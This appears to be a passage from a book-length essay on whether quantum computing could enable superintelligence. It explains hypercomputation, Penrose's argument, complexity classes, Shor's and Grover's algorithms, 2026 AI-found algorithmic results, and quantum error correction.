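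Santos and Bashford-Rogers estimate amplitudes for circuits with up to 4,096 qubits by sampling paths at random instead of adding up all of them. So a large number of qubits does not by itself make a circuit hard to simulate. Sampling works badly when many paths nearly cancel, and quantum algorithms rely on this cancelling.

The first of two remaining possible loopholes is rounding, since an ordinary computer cannot store an infinite decimal such as 1/√2 exactly. But quantum gates preserve the total squared size of the amplitudes, so later gates do not magnify earlier errors. At worst, the errors from all the gates add up, and carrying a few more digits makes the result as accurate as needed.

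The second is randomness. Someone who keeps measuring fresh qubits in equal superposition will almost certainly get a sequence of bits that no program could generate. But this does not help to answer questions. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question correctly at least two times out of three, an ordinary computer can calculate the probability of each answer and report the likelier one. Quantum and ordinary computers can therefore solve the same problems, and differ only in how long they take.

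### Proposals for hypercomputation

Some proposals for quantum hypercomputation rely on amplitudes having infinitely many possible values. But errors do not grow, so changing an amplitude in its twentieth decimal place changes the outcome probabilities by a similarly tiny amount, which no feasible experiment would detect.

In 1997 Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang showed that quantum computers could, in theory, solve undecidable problems, which no ordinary computer can solve, if their gates could have any amplitudes. Let *p* be a number whose *k*-th binary digit is 1 if the *k*-th program halts and 0 if it does not. A qubit that gives the outcome 1 with probability *p* would encode every answer to the halting problem.

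But a coin that lands heads with probability *p* would encode the answers too. Reading *k* binary digits of *p* takes on the order of 4ᵏ tosses, or about 36 years for 30 digits at a billion tosses a second. Quantum methods could reduce this to roughly 2ᵏ uses of a gate. The main obstacle is that whoever builds the coin or the gate could set *p* correctly only if they already knew the answers.

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed another route in the early 2000s. No ordinary computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. Kieu suggested encoding an equation in the energy levels of a quantum system, changing the system slowly from a simple starting state, and reading the answer from its lowest-energy state. The system reliably ends in that state only if the change is slow enough, and critics objected that nobody can calculate in advance how slow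 that is. *Quantum Hypercomputation* (2022) concludes that quantum algorithms may outperform classical ones but have so far solved only problems that are computable in the classical sense.

A third type of proposal tries to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. A machine that took half a minute for its first step, a quarter of a minute for its second, and so on would finish infinitely many steps within a minute. It could solve the halting problem by running a program and seeing whether it stopped. General relativity seems to allow something similar. In certain spacetimes, including the mathematical description of a rotating, charged black hole, a computer could run for an infinite time while an observer waiting for its signal aged only a little.

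Borsten and Kim (2026) conclude in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum effects rule out these schemes. In the simplest case, an observer saves time by accelerating while the computer coasts. Quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer detects heat radiation even in empty space, at a temperature that rises with the acceleration. If the observer can survive temperatures up to *T*, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most proportional to *T* times the observer's waiting time. The speed-up can be enormous but never infinite, so quantum physics prevents hypercomputation by this route.

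Borsten and Kim leave out observers made purely of information, which could travel as a light signal and experience no wait. A digital superintelligence might be such an observer, but travelling this way would help it no more than pausing its program while another computer worked, because that computer would still complete only finitely many steps.

### Grabowska and Gunia's argument

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, use the failure of hypercomputation to argue that quantum technology does not enable superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

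1. Since the beginnings of computing, people have tied the creation of superintelligence to increases in computing power.
2. Classical machines have limited computing power.
3. Some writers expect quantum computers to pass those limits and so make superintelligence easier to achieve.
4. Physics sets hard limits on computing power that hold for every machine, including quantum computers.

They conclude that quantum computers cannot help create superintelligence if current physical theories are good approximations and superintelligence depends on greater computing power.

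The conclusion does not follow from the four premises, because a machine can add a great deal of computing power without exceeding a limit that holds for every machine. Given enough time, a clerk with pencil and paper could compute anything a graphics chip can, yet modern AI depends on graphics chips. If a machine had to hypercompute in order to contribute, graphics chips could not have contributed either.

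Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only performance far above the human level. Nobody has shown that people compute uncomputable functions, so a system could greatly surpass people without computing such functions. Grabowska and Gunia write that reaching a technological singularity through quantum computing seems to require exceeding the limits of both computability and computing time, and they cite Goertzel's 2013 essay among other sources. But Goertzel mentioned quantum computing only as one of several technologies that might contribute.

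Their abstract claims only that superintelligence will not come about solely through quantum technologies, which is much easier to defend. They also consider whether quantum computers could speed up existing AI methods, and find too little evidence that this would lead to general intelligence. New algorithms could change that judgement, but not the limits of computability, which are theorems.

The paper also contains several technical errors. It describes amplitudes as complex numbers that represent probabilities, but only their squared magnitudes do. It also states that no machine could factor whole numbers in finite time before Shor's algorithm. An ordinary computer can do this by trying every smaller number as a divisor. Shor's quantum method takes far fewer steps, but it solves a problem that was already computable.

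Grabowska and Gunia also write that BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, does not overlap with NP. By the definitions in the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the two classes do overlap, since both contain every problem in P. Elsewhere, Grabowska and Gunia correctly say that the relationship between BQP and NP is unknown, and that researchers only conjecture that BQP does not contain all of NP. Holevo's theorem, which they cite on this point, does not settle the question, since a yes-or-no problem needs only one bit of output.

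Grabowska and Gunia's doubts about "quantum supremacy" come from using the term in two senses. Sometimes they mean computing what no Turing machine can, which is also impossible for quantum computers. But the physicist John Preskill introduced the term in 2012 for quantum computers doing tasks that ordinary computers cannot do in practice. Google researchers reported doing such a task in 2019, five years before Grabowska and Gunia judged quantum supremacy infeasible.

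### Penrose's argument about human understanding

Hypercomputation would matter much more if human thought involved it, because a machine might then need it just to match people. Since his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it does, building on an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961.

The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let F be a system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If F is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, then there is a true statement G that has no proof in F. Roughly, G is the statement that F contains no proof of G.

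Suppose F captures everything that human mathematicians can establish. They can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F cannot prove G, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concludes that no computer program captures human mathematical understanding.

The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. But people make mistakes, and a system that described their reasoning might be too complicated for them to recognise as their own. Penrose answered that people can correct their mistakes, and that what counts is what they can establish beyond doubt. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself,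 whether or not that reasoning is computable. If so, we should reject that assumption, and nothing about computers follows from Penrose's argument.

Even if Penrose is right, a quantum computer would not help, because ordinary computers can compute everything it can. Penrose accepts this, but he expects a future theory of quantum gravity to include non-computable processes. In the 1990s, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that such processes occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. On their account, superpositions in the microtubules collapse after about ħ/*E*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. They hold that each collapse contributes to a moment of consciousness, so the superpositions have to last for roughly tens of milliseconds.

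In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the surroundings would destroy superpositions in microtubules after about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that better assumptions gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still hundreds of times too short for a process lasting 25 milliseconds, but Hameroff and his colleagues suggested that shielding inside the cell could make the superpositions last long enough.

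Recent experiments have not settled the dispute. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and found that they took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Michael Wiest, who led the study, cited it in a 2025 review as support for the quantum account. The result suggests that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia, but the drug could also affect their ordinary functions, such as transport within cells. On the other side, an underground experiment in Italy looked for the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts, and its 2020 results ruled that model out, but Penrose's own version does not predict the radiation.

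Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make an argument against machine intelligence that does not depend on uncomputable processes. They accept that a computer could calculate the behaviour of a complex system if someone supplied the right equations and starting conditions, but argue that nobody can obtain these for a brain, which has around 10²⁶ interacting particles. If so, a quantum computer would not help, because it needs the same information. But their argument limits a superintelligence only if it must reproduce the workings of a human being, and the AI systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026 did so without a model of anyone's brain. Their case is stronger for conversation and other open-ended activities, where they think past data are a poor guide to new situations.

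### Physical limits on any computer

Physics also limits how much a computer can store and how fast it can run. Under the Bekenstein bound, a system of radius *R* and total energy *E* can store at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light. Borsten and Kim note that a black hole should reach this bound exactly.

Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. If each elementary operation involves such a change, the system can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second.

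In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these ideas to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Converting its whole mass into energy would supply about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Today's fastest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Lloyd estimated the machine's memory at about 10³¹ bits, well below the Bekenstein bound of roughly 10⁴² bits for an object that size and mass. The machine would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees.

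These limits already assume quantum mechanics, as Planck's constant in both formulas indicates, so they apply to quantum computers too. However, Stephen Jordan showed in 2017 that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation, and that a firm limit also requires assuming bounds on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel.

Exponential growth would still severely limit Lloyd's machine. If each attempt took only one operation, it could try every setting of 168 yes-or-no switches in a second, 193 in a year, and 227 in the present age of the universe. Even a computer at the limits of physics would need a method that takes fewer steps to solve larger problems of this kind.

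## Which problems a quantum computer solves faster, and by how much

Quantum computers can solve some problems in fewer steps, but the speedup varies widely. For factoring whole numbers or simulating molecules, it grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the size of the problem. For searching through possibilities with no information about where to look, the number of steps falls only to its square root. For sorting a list by comparing its entries, the speedup is at most a constant factor.

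### The class BQP

BQP stands for "bounded-error quantum polynomial time". A yes-or-no problem belongs to it if a quantum computer can answer every instance correctly with probability at least two-thirds, using a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The two-thirds threshold is a convention, since repeating the program reduces the error: the majority answer from 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand. An ordinary computer must also be able to write out the list of gates in polynomial time, so that nobody can build the answer into the circuit's design.

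Complexity theorists compare BQP with P, NP and PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

| Relation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BQP contains P | Proved | Quantum gates can carry out the steps of any ordinary program |
| PSPACE contains BQP | Proved | An ordinary computer can add up the paths through a quantum circuit one at a time |
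| PSPACE contains NP | Proved | An ordinary computer can try each possible solution in turn and reuse the same memory |
| BQP is larger than P | Conjectured | Nobody has found fast ordinary methods for factoring or for simulating quantum systems |
| BQP does not contain all of NP | Conjectured | Quantum computers cannot search a sealed box in polynomial time |
| NP does not contain all of BQP | Conjectured | Some quantum computations seem to leave nothing that an ordinary computer could check quickly |

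Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than P. Because BQP lies between P and PSPACE, such a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved either. Claims of an exponential speed-up on practical problems therefore compare a quantum method with the best ordinary method found so far, and a better ordinary method can shrink or remove the speed-up.

### Factoring by finding a period

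The mathematician Peter Shor discovered the most famous quantum algorithm in 1994. It finds the factors of a whole number by turning the task into a search for a repeating pattern.

To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Divide the successive powers of 7 by 15 and write down the remainders, starting with 7⁰ = 1:

1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, …

The pattern repeats with period 4, so 7⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15, and 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. We can factor 7⁴ − 1 as (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides this product but neither 48 nor 50, each must share a factor with 15. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

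Some choices fail. With 14 in place of 7, the period is 2, and the two numbers are 13 and 15. The first shares no factor with 15 and the second is 15 itself, so the program picks another number. If the number to be factored is odd and has at least two different prime factors, at least half of the choices work.

An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period. For a number with 600 digits, the period may have hundreds of digits too, so nobody could write out the list until it repeats. A quantum computer finds the period by interference.

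In this example, the computer puts a first group of four qubits into an equal superposition of the numbers 0 to 15 and calculates each number's remainder in a second group of qubits. If measuring the second group gives 4, the first group is then in an equal superposition of 2, 6, 10 and 14, the positions with that remainder. Measuring the first group now would give only one of these positions at random, and a new run would probably produce a different remainder with different positions.

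The computer therefore applies a quantum Fourier transform, a set of gates that generalises the Hadamard gate. Each position *x* contributes to the amplitude of each outcome *y*, and the contribution is an arrow turned through *xy*/16 of a full circle. For two of the outcomes, the arrows behave as follows:

| Outcome *y* | Turns for positions 2, 6, 10 and 14 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ½, 1½, 2½, 3½ | All four arrows point the same way and add up |
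| 2 | ¼, ¾, 1¼, 1¾ | The arrows point in opposite directions and cancel |

The only possible outcomes are 0, 4, 8 and 12, each with probability ¼. A different remainder would shift all the positions by the same amount. For each outcome, this would turn all the arrows by the same angle and leave the probability unchanged.

Dividing the outcome by 16 gives 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The denominator of ¼ and ¾ is the period, 4. The fraction ½ suggests a period of 2, which can be quickly ruled out, and 0 gives no information about the period, so half of the runs succeed. For larger numbers, the period rarely divides the number of values the register can hold, but the outcomes still cluster close to the right fractions. A register with twice as many qubits as the number has bits is long enough to recover the period from them.

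Shor's algorithm, using simple methods of multiplication, needs on the order of *n*³ gates to factor an *n*-bit number, so doubling the number's length multiplies the work by eight. The number field sieve, the fastest factoring method in general use on ordinary computers, needs about 10³⁵ steps for a 2,048-bit number according to the standard formula, and doubling that length multiplies the steps by about a trillion. Many writers call this speed-up exponential, although the sieve's running time grows more slowly than a true exponential.

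The quantum speed-up for factoring assumes that ordinary computers have no fast way to factor, which nobody has proved. Most researchers think factoring is not NP-complete, so they don't expect the speed-up to extend to the hardest problems in NP. The speed-up's main use would be to break widely used encryption, including RSA. That would give a superintelligence access to other people's secrets but would not make it better at reasoning in general.

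### Simulating molecules and materials

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1981 that a machine built from quantum parts could simulate other quantum systems without the exponentially growing resources that ordinary computers need. The state of a hundred interacting two-state particles has about 10³⁰ amplitudes, but a quantum computer can hold it in a hundred qubits.

Seth Lloyd described a general method for simulating quantum systems in 1996. The programmer represents each particle by one or more qubits and divides the simulated time into short steps. In nature all the forces between the particles act at once, but in each step the computer applies them one after another, using a few gates for each. This introduces an error, which shrinks as the steps get shorter. When each particle interacts with only a few others at a time, the number of gates grows polynomially with the number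 of particles and the simulated time.

Simulating quantum systems is the most secure of the exponential speed-ups, because it is as hard as any problem in BQP. Any quantum circuit can be translated into a physical system whose natural motion carries out the same computation. An ordinary computer that could simulate every quantum system in polynomial time could therefore also run Shor's algorithm, and quantum computers would have no exponential advantage on any yes-or-no problem. A fast factoring method for ordinary computers, however, would not weaken the case for a simulation speed-up.

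Many quantum systems are easier to simulate than the general case. Chemists already calculate the properties of ordinary molecules well with approximate methods, which work when the electrons influence one another only weakly. A quantum computer helps most when the electrons influence one another strongly, as in some superconductors and in the clusters of metal atoms inside certain enzymes.

Chemists often want to find a system's lowest-energy state, which is harder than simulating its motion. Researchers expect the worst cases to be too hard for quantum computers as well as classical ones. The usual quantum method needs a starting state that already resembles the lowest-energy state.

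An AI system that designs materials or drugs could use a quantum computer as a source of data. For example, it could propose a thousand compounds, use the quantum computer to calculate how strongly each binds to a target, and send only the best to a laboratory. The calculation yields a few numbers for each compound, and calculating an energy ten times more precisely takes about ten times as many steps. It also includes only what the programmer put into the model, so a calculated binding strength would not show, for example, how a patient's liver breaks down the drug.

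Some speed-ups of this kind apply to problems outside quantum physics. In 2023 Ryan Babbush and colleagues described a quantum method for calculating the motion of a large network of masses connected by springs. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of masses, provided that a short rule describes the network and the question concerns a summary such as the energy of a few masses. Reading out the position of every mass would take long enough to eliminate the advantage.

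### Grover's algorithm

As the example of the lock with a 20-bit code showed, a quantum computer cannot try every setting at once and read off the right one, because a single round of interference raises the probability of the right setting only slightly. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to repeat the round so that these gains accumulate.

Suppose a lock has four settings, and the third is correct. The computer starts with an equal superposition of the four settings and makes one query, which flips the sign of the correct setting's amplitude. A second operation then reflects every amplitude about the average of all four, so an amplitude *a* becomes twice the average minus *a*.

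| Stage | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the query | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| After the reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the query the average amplitude is ¼, so reflecting each amplitude about the average turns ½ into 0 and −½ into 1. A measurement gives the right setting with certainty after one query, while someone trying the settings by hand may need three attempts to be sure.

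In Grover's algorithm, the right setting out of *N* starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N*, and each query in the early rounds adds about 2/√*N*. The amplitude therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries, and the probability of finding the right setting grows roughly with the square of that number. For a trillion settings, 1,000 random guesses have a one in a billion chance of success, while 1,000 rounds of Grover's algorithm have a chance of about four in a million.

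The probability of measuring the correct setting comes close to 1 after about (π/4)√*N* rounds. For *N* = 10¹², that is about 785,000 queries, whereas trying the settings one by one takes 500 billion on average. The user has to stop at the right moment, because further rounds reduce the probability, which is near zero after 1.57 million rounds.

### Why nobody can search a sealed box faster

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in a 1997 paper that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than a square-root speedup when searching a "black box", which a program can query but not inspect. A simplified version of the proof shows why the square root appears.

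Suppose a program makes *T* queries to a box with no right setting. In each query, the squared amplitudes of the *N* settings add up to at most 1, so over the whole run they add up to at most *T*. At least one setting must therefore have a total of at most *T*/*N*.

If the program runs again with that neglected setting as the right one, each query differs from before only in the sign of one amplitude, which changes the state by at most twice the size of that amplitude. The squares of these *T* amplitudes' sizes add up to at most *T*/*N*, so the sizes themselves add up to at most *T*/√*N*. The final state therefore differs from that of the earlier run by at most 2*T*/√*N*.

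The program has to tell the two boxes apart by its final state, so Helstrom's limit on distinguishing states applies. To be right two times out of three, it needs the final states for the two boxes to be at least ⅓ apart, so the number of queries, *T*, must be at least √*N*/6. For a trillion settings that is about 167,000 queries. In 1999 Christof Zalka closed the gap between this bound and Grover's algorithm by showing that the algorithm is exactly optimal.

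This theorem sets a minimum number of queries for every program, including one that a superintelligence might write, and it assumes nothing about which problems are hard. Finding the correct setting for a box with 300 yes-or-no switches would take about 10⁴⁵ queries. But the proof applies only when a program can learn about the box solely by testing settings. A solver who understands the mechanism may need no search at all.

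A related result from November 2026 shows how much quantum speedups depend on structure in the data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that the company Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that when a yes-or-no question concerns random bits, an ordinary algorithm can match any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only polynomially more queries.

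If a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. The AI proved that such a polynomial must either be almost constant or depend substantially on at least one bit. An ordinary algorithm can look up that bit, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial is almost constant and its value gives the answer.

Some people on social media took this to mean that quantum computers had lost their advantage. Aaronson replies that it doesn't affect the simulation of physics and chemistry, or Shor's algorithm, which relies on a periodic pattern rather than random data. He adds that Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speed-ups are possible even with random data if the task is to find something rather than to answer a yes-or-no question.

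### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Practical search problems are rarely black boxes, which reveal only whether a guess is correct. A scheduling program, for example, has the full list of constraints, and an ordinary computer can use it too. In 2023 the physicists Miles Stoudenmire and Xavier Waintal argued on this basis that Grover's algorithm has no general advantage. Aaronson replied in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)* that complexity theorists had known this for decades. According to him, the speed-up is provable for black boxes, plausible for some explicit problems and absent for others.

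His example of a plausible case is CircuitSAT, which asks whether any input makes a given logic circuit output 1. Nobody knew an ordinary algorithm even slightly faster than trying every input. 3-SAT is different because its formulas have a simpler form. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", with at most three variables per condition, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but ordinary algorithms have long solved it faster than brute force.

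| Method for 3-SAT | Steps, roughly | With 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer's ordinary algorithm (1985) | 1.618ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Grover's algorithm on every assignment | 1.414ⁿ | 10¹⁵ |
| Schöning's ordinary algorithm (1999) | 1.333ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Schöning's algorithm with a quantum speed-up | 1.155ⁿ | 2 × 10⁶ |

Running Grover's algorithm directly on 3-SAT is slower than using Schöning's algorithm, a good ordinary method that makes many random attempts, each with a small chance of success. Combining the two is faster, because a generalised form of Grover's algorithm reduces the number of attempts to its square root.

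All of these running times are exponential, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that there is some fixed number *c* above zero, possibly tiny, such that every ordinary algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that as *n*, the number of variables, grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. The algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, uses no randomness, and counts the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any.

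OpenAI's algorithm does the same for conditions of any fixed length. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), and there is a proof of the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

For long enough formulas, this beats every method in the table, including the quantum one. It also overturns the quantum version of the hypothesis. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states that version as the conjecture that, when the conditions are long enough, no quantum algorithm can substantially beat the square root of brute force's running time. An ordinary algorithm now does so, and a quantum computer could run it.

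"Long enough" means very long, however. If the constant in OpenAI's exponent were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 97% of *n*, and the algorithm would overtake 1.333ⁿ only for formulas with more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better versions may overtake it at smaller sizes. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs within days that aimed for simplicity rather than speed, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that other researchers are already studying the new algorithms and their consequences.

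The result also does not extend to every problem in NP. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems the improvement carries over to, including Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network. The improvement disappears if the chosen points must also form a connected network, because describing connectedness in a 3-SAT formula takes on the order of *n* log *n* variables, and the saving is too small to make up for the longer formula.

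Computational Complexity makes the same point about finding the shortest route through a list of cities and choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. CircuitSAT should be an exception for a similar reason, since the usual translation into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate in the circuit.

In the adding-up problem, a computer must find a selection from 100 numbers that adds up to a target. Instead of trying all 2¹⁰⁰ selections, an ordinary computer can split the list in half, write down the roughly 10¹⁵ sums that each half can produce, and look for a pair, one from each half, that adds up to the target. That takes around 10¹⁵ steps, no more than Grover's algorithm would need to search all the selections directly on a quantum computer.

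A quantum computer does better by storing the 8.6 billion sums that 33 of the numbers can produce, then using Grover's algorithm to check selections from the other 67 against the stored list. This takes about 9.5 billion queries. The saving is substantial but less than a square-root speedup, and it requires a memory that the computer can query in superposition.

P versus NP remains open. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, but no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. It is also unknown whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The black-box theorem shows that search alone cannot, so a fast quantum algorithm would have to exploit the specific structure of these problems.

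Researchers are now looking for weaker assumptions to replace the refuted one. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) proposes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, under which no ordinary algorithm reduces the exponent of the running time to a fixed power of the input length below 1, such as its square root. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, but it is also a conjecture. They do not affect the bound of Bennett and colleagues, which is a theorem.

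### Decoded quantum interferometry

Most optimisation problems don't require a perfect solution, and a quantum computer might find good solutions faster. The leading candidate algorithm is decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan, Noah Shutty and colleagues at Google posted in 2024 and published in 2025.

Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Speedup Found for Huge Class of Hard Problems* describes its main test problem as finding a curve that passes through as many of a given set of points as possible. The curve must be a polynomial of limited degree, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. At each horizontal position, about half of the possible heights count as a hit.

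If the polynomial has one adjustable coefficient for every ten positions, the obvious ordinary method uses the coefficients to hit a tenth of the positions exactly and hits about half of the others by luck, for a total of about 55% (10% + 45%). The quantum method reaches about 72%, and the ordinary algorithms it was compared with would need exponential time to do as well.

The goal is to prepare a superposition of all the curves in which better curves have larger amplitudes, so that a measurement is likely to return a good one. This state is hard to build directly. Its Fourier transform is easier to build, but the computer must then remove leftover information that would spoil the interference. Removing it is the same problem as correcting errors in a coded message, for which engineers have had fast methods since the 1960s.

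The method applies only where errors in the related code are easy to correct, so it is not a general solution to optimisation. Quanta Magazine reported in March 2025 that no ordinary algorithm had matched it, but Ronald de Wolf, a theorist in the Netherlands, thought it quite possible that one would. Ewin Tang, a computer scientist known for finding ordinary algorithms that match quantum ones, thought the problem deserved attention from people who work on ordinary algorithms.

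### The lattice algorithm of November 2026

Because Shor's algorithm threatens current encryption, governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" systems, which should withstand quantum computers. Many of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the sender hides a message by moving a short distance away from a grid point. The receiver can easily find the nearest point using a special description of the grid that the attacker lacks.

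The most efficient systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity allows smaller keys. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its internal research models, that exploits this regularity. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored it.

The running time depends on the size *n* of each structured block and the number *k* of blocks, called the rank. For a fixed rank it is quasi-polynomial, which means that *n* is raised to a power proportional to log *n*, giving growth between polynomial and exponential. For *n* = 1,024, *n*³ is about 10⁹, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

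Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that certain structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. The threat to encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce this growth with rank.

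The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

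The standards also avoid the conditions under which the new algorithm does well, because they keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain security by raising the rank. The group expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make systems in use easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

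Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other results it published at the same time strengthen the case for their security. The new speed-up, like Shor's, depends on a regularity in the problem.

### AI on both sides of the comparison

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems both narrowed and widened the quantum advantage within about six weeks. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave ordinary computers a method for 3-SAT that beats the best proposed quantum methods on large enough inputs. The lattice algorithm gave quantum computers a lead on problems that cryptographers had chosen because they seemed hard for both kinds of machine. Both results affected the same lattices, since CIRG mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers that build on the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time.

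These results bear on Yampolskiy's claim that switching to quantum computing avoids most limits of complexity. The assumed limit for 3-SAT was a conjecture about ordinary computers, and AI overturned it with an algorithm that runs on ordinary computers. A system much better than people at finding algorithms would probably overturn more such conjectures, and some of its discoveries would reduce the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones.

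A quantum computer can also run any new algorithm found for ordinary computers, though more slowly per step, because BQP contains P. A new quantum algorithm helps only those who have a quantum computer. A superintelligence would therefore lose nothing in principle by having both kinds of machine. The practical question is how often the quantum computer would save enough steps to make up for its slower and more error-prone gates.

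## What error correction costs, and what quantum computers can do in 2026

Counting an algorithm's steps ignores errors, and real quantum gates make many. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, note that two-qubit gates on the best many-qubit machines had only recently reached 99.9% reliability, while many applications need error rates below one in ten billion. Engineers can close this gap by building each reliable qubit out of many unreliable ones, but this slows every operation so much that many of the smaller speed-ups disappear.

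### Decoherence

Qubits develop errors largely because they interact with their surroundings. A stray photon that scatters differently depending on whether a qubit is 0 or 1 carries away a record of the qubit's value. This has the same effect as a measurement, even if nobody reads the record. Physicists call the resulting loss of interference decoherence.

The experiment with two Hadamard gates shows how much damage a partial record does. If nothing disturbs the qubit, the final measurement always gives 0. Now suppose that between the gates the surroundings end up in the state |E₀⟩ if the qubit is 0 and |E₁⟩ if it is 1. When the overlap of these two states is a real number, the chance of getting 0 at the end is

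½(1 + ⟨E₀|E₁⟩).

If the states are identical, the surroundings hold no record and the chance is still 1. If they are perfectly distinguishable, the chance falls to ½, as it does after a measurement between the gates.

### Finding errors without reading the data

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown qubit, and measuring the qubit would destroy its superposition. But the machine that failed to copy a qubit in the proof of the no-cloning theorem produces something useful. Applied to two blank qubits, it turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

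α|000⟩ + β|111⟩.

If noise flips the second qubit, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩. The computer can check whether neighbouring qubits agree. To compare two qubits, it takes a spare qubit in |0⟩, flips the spare once for each of the two that is 1, and measures only the spare. The result is the parity of the pair, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

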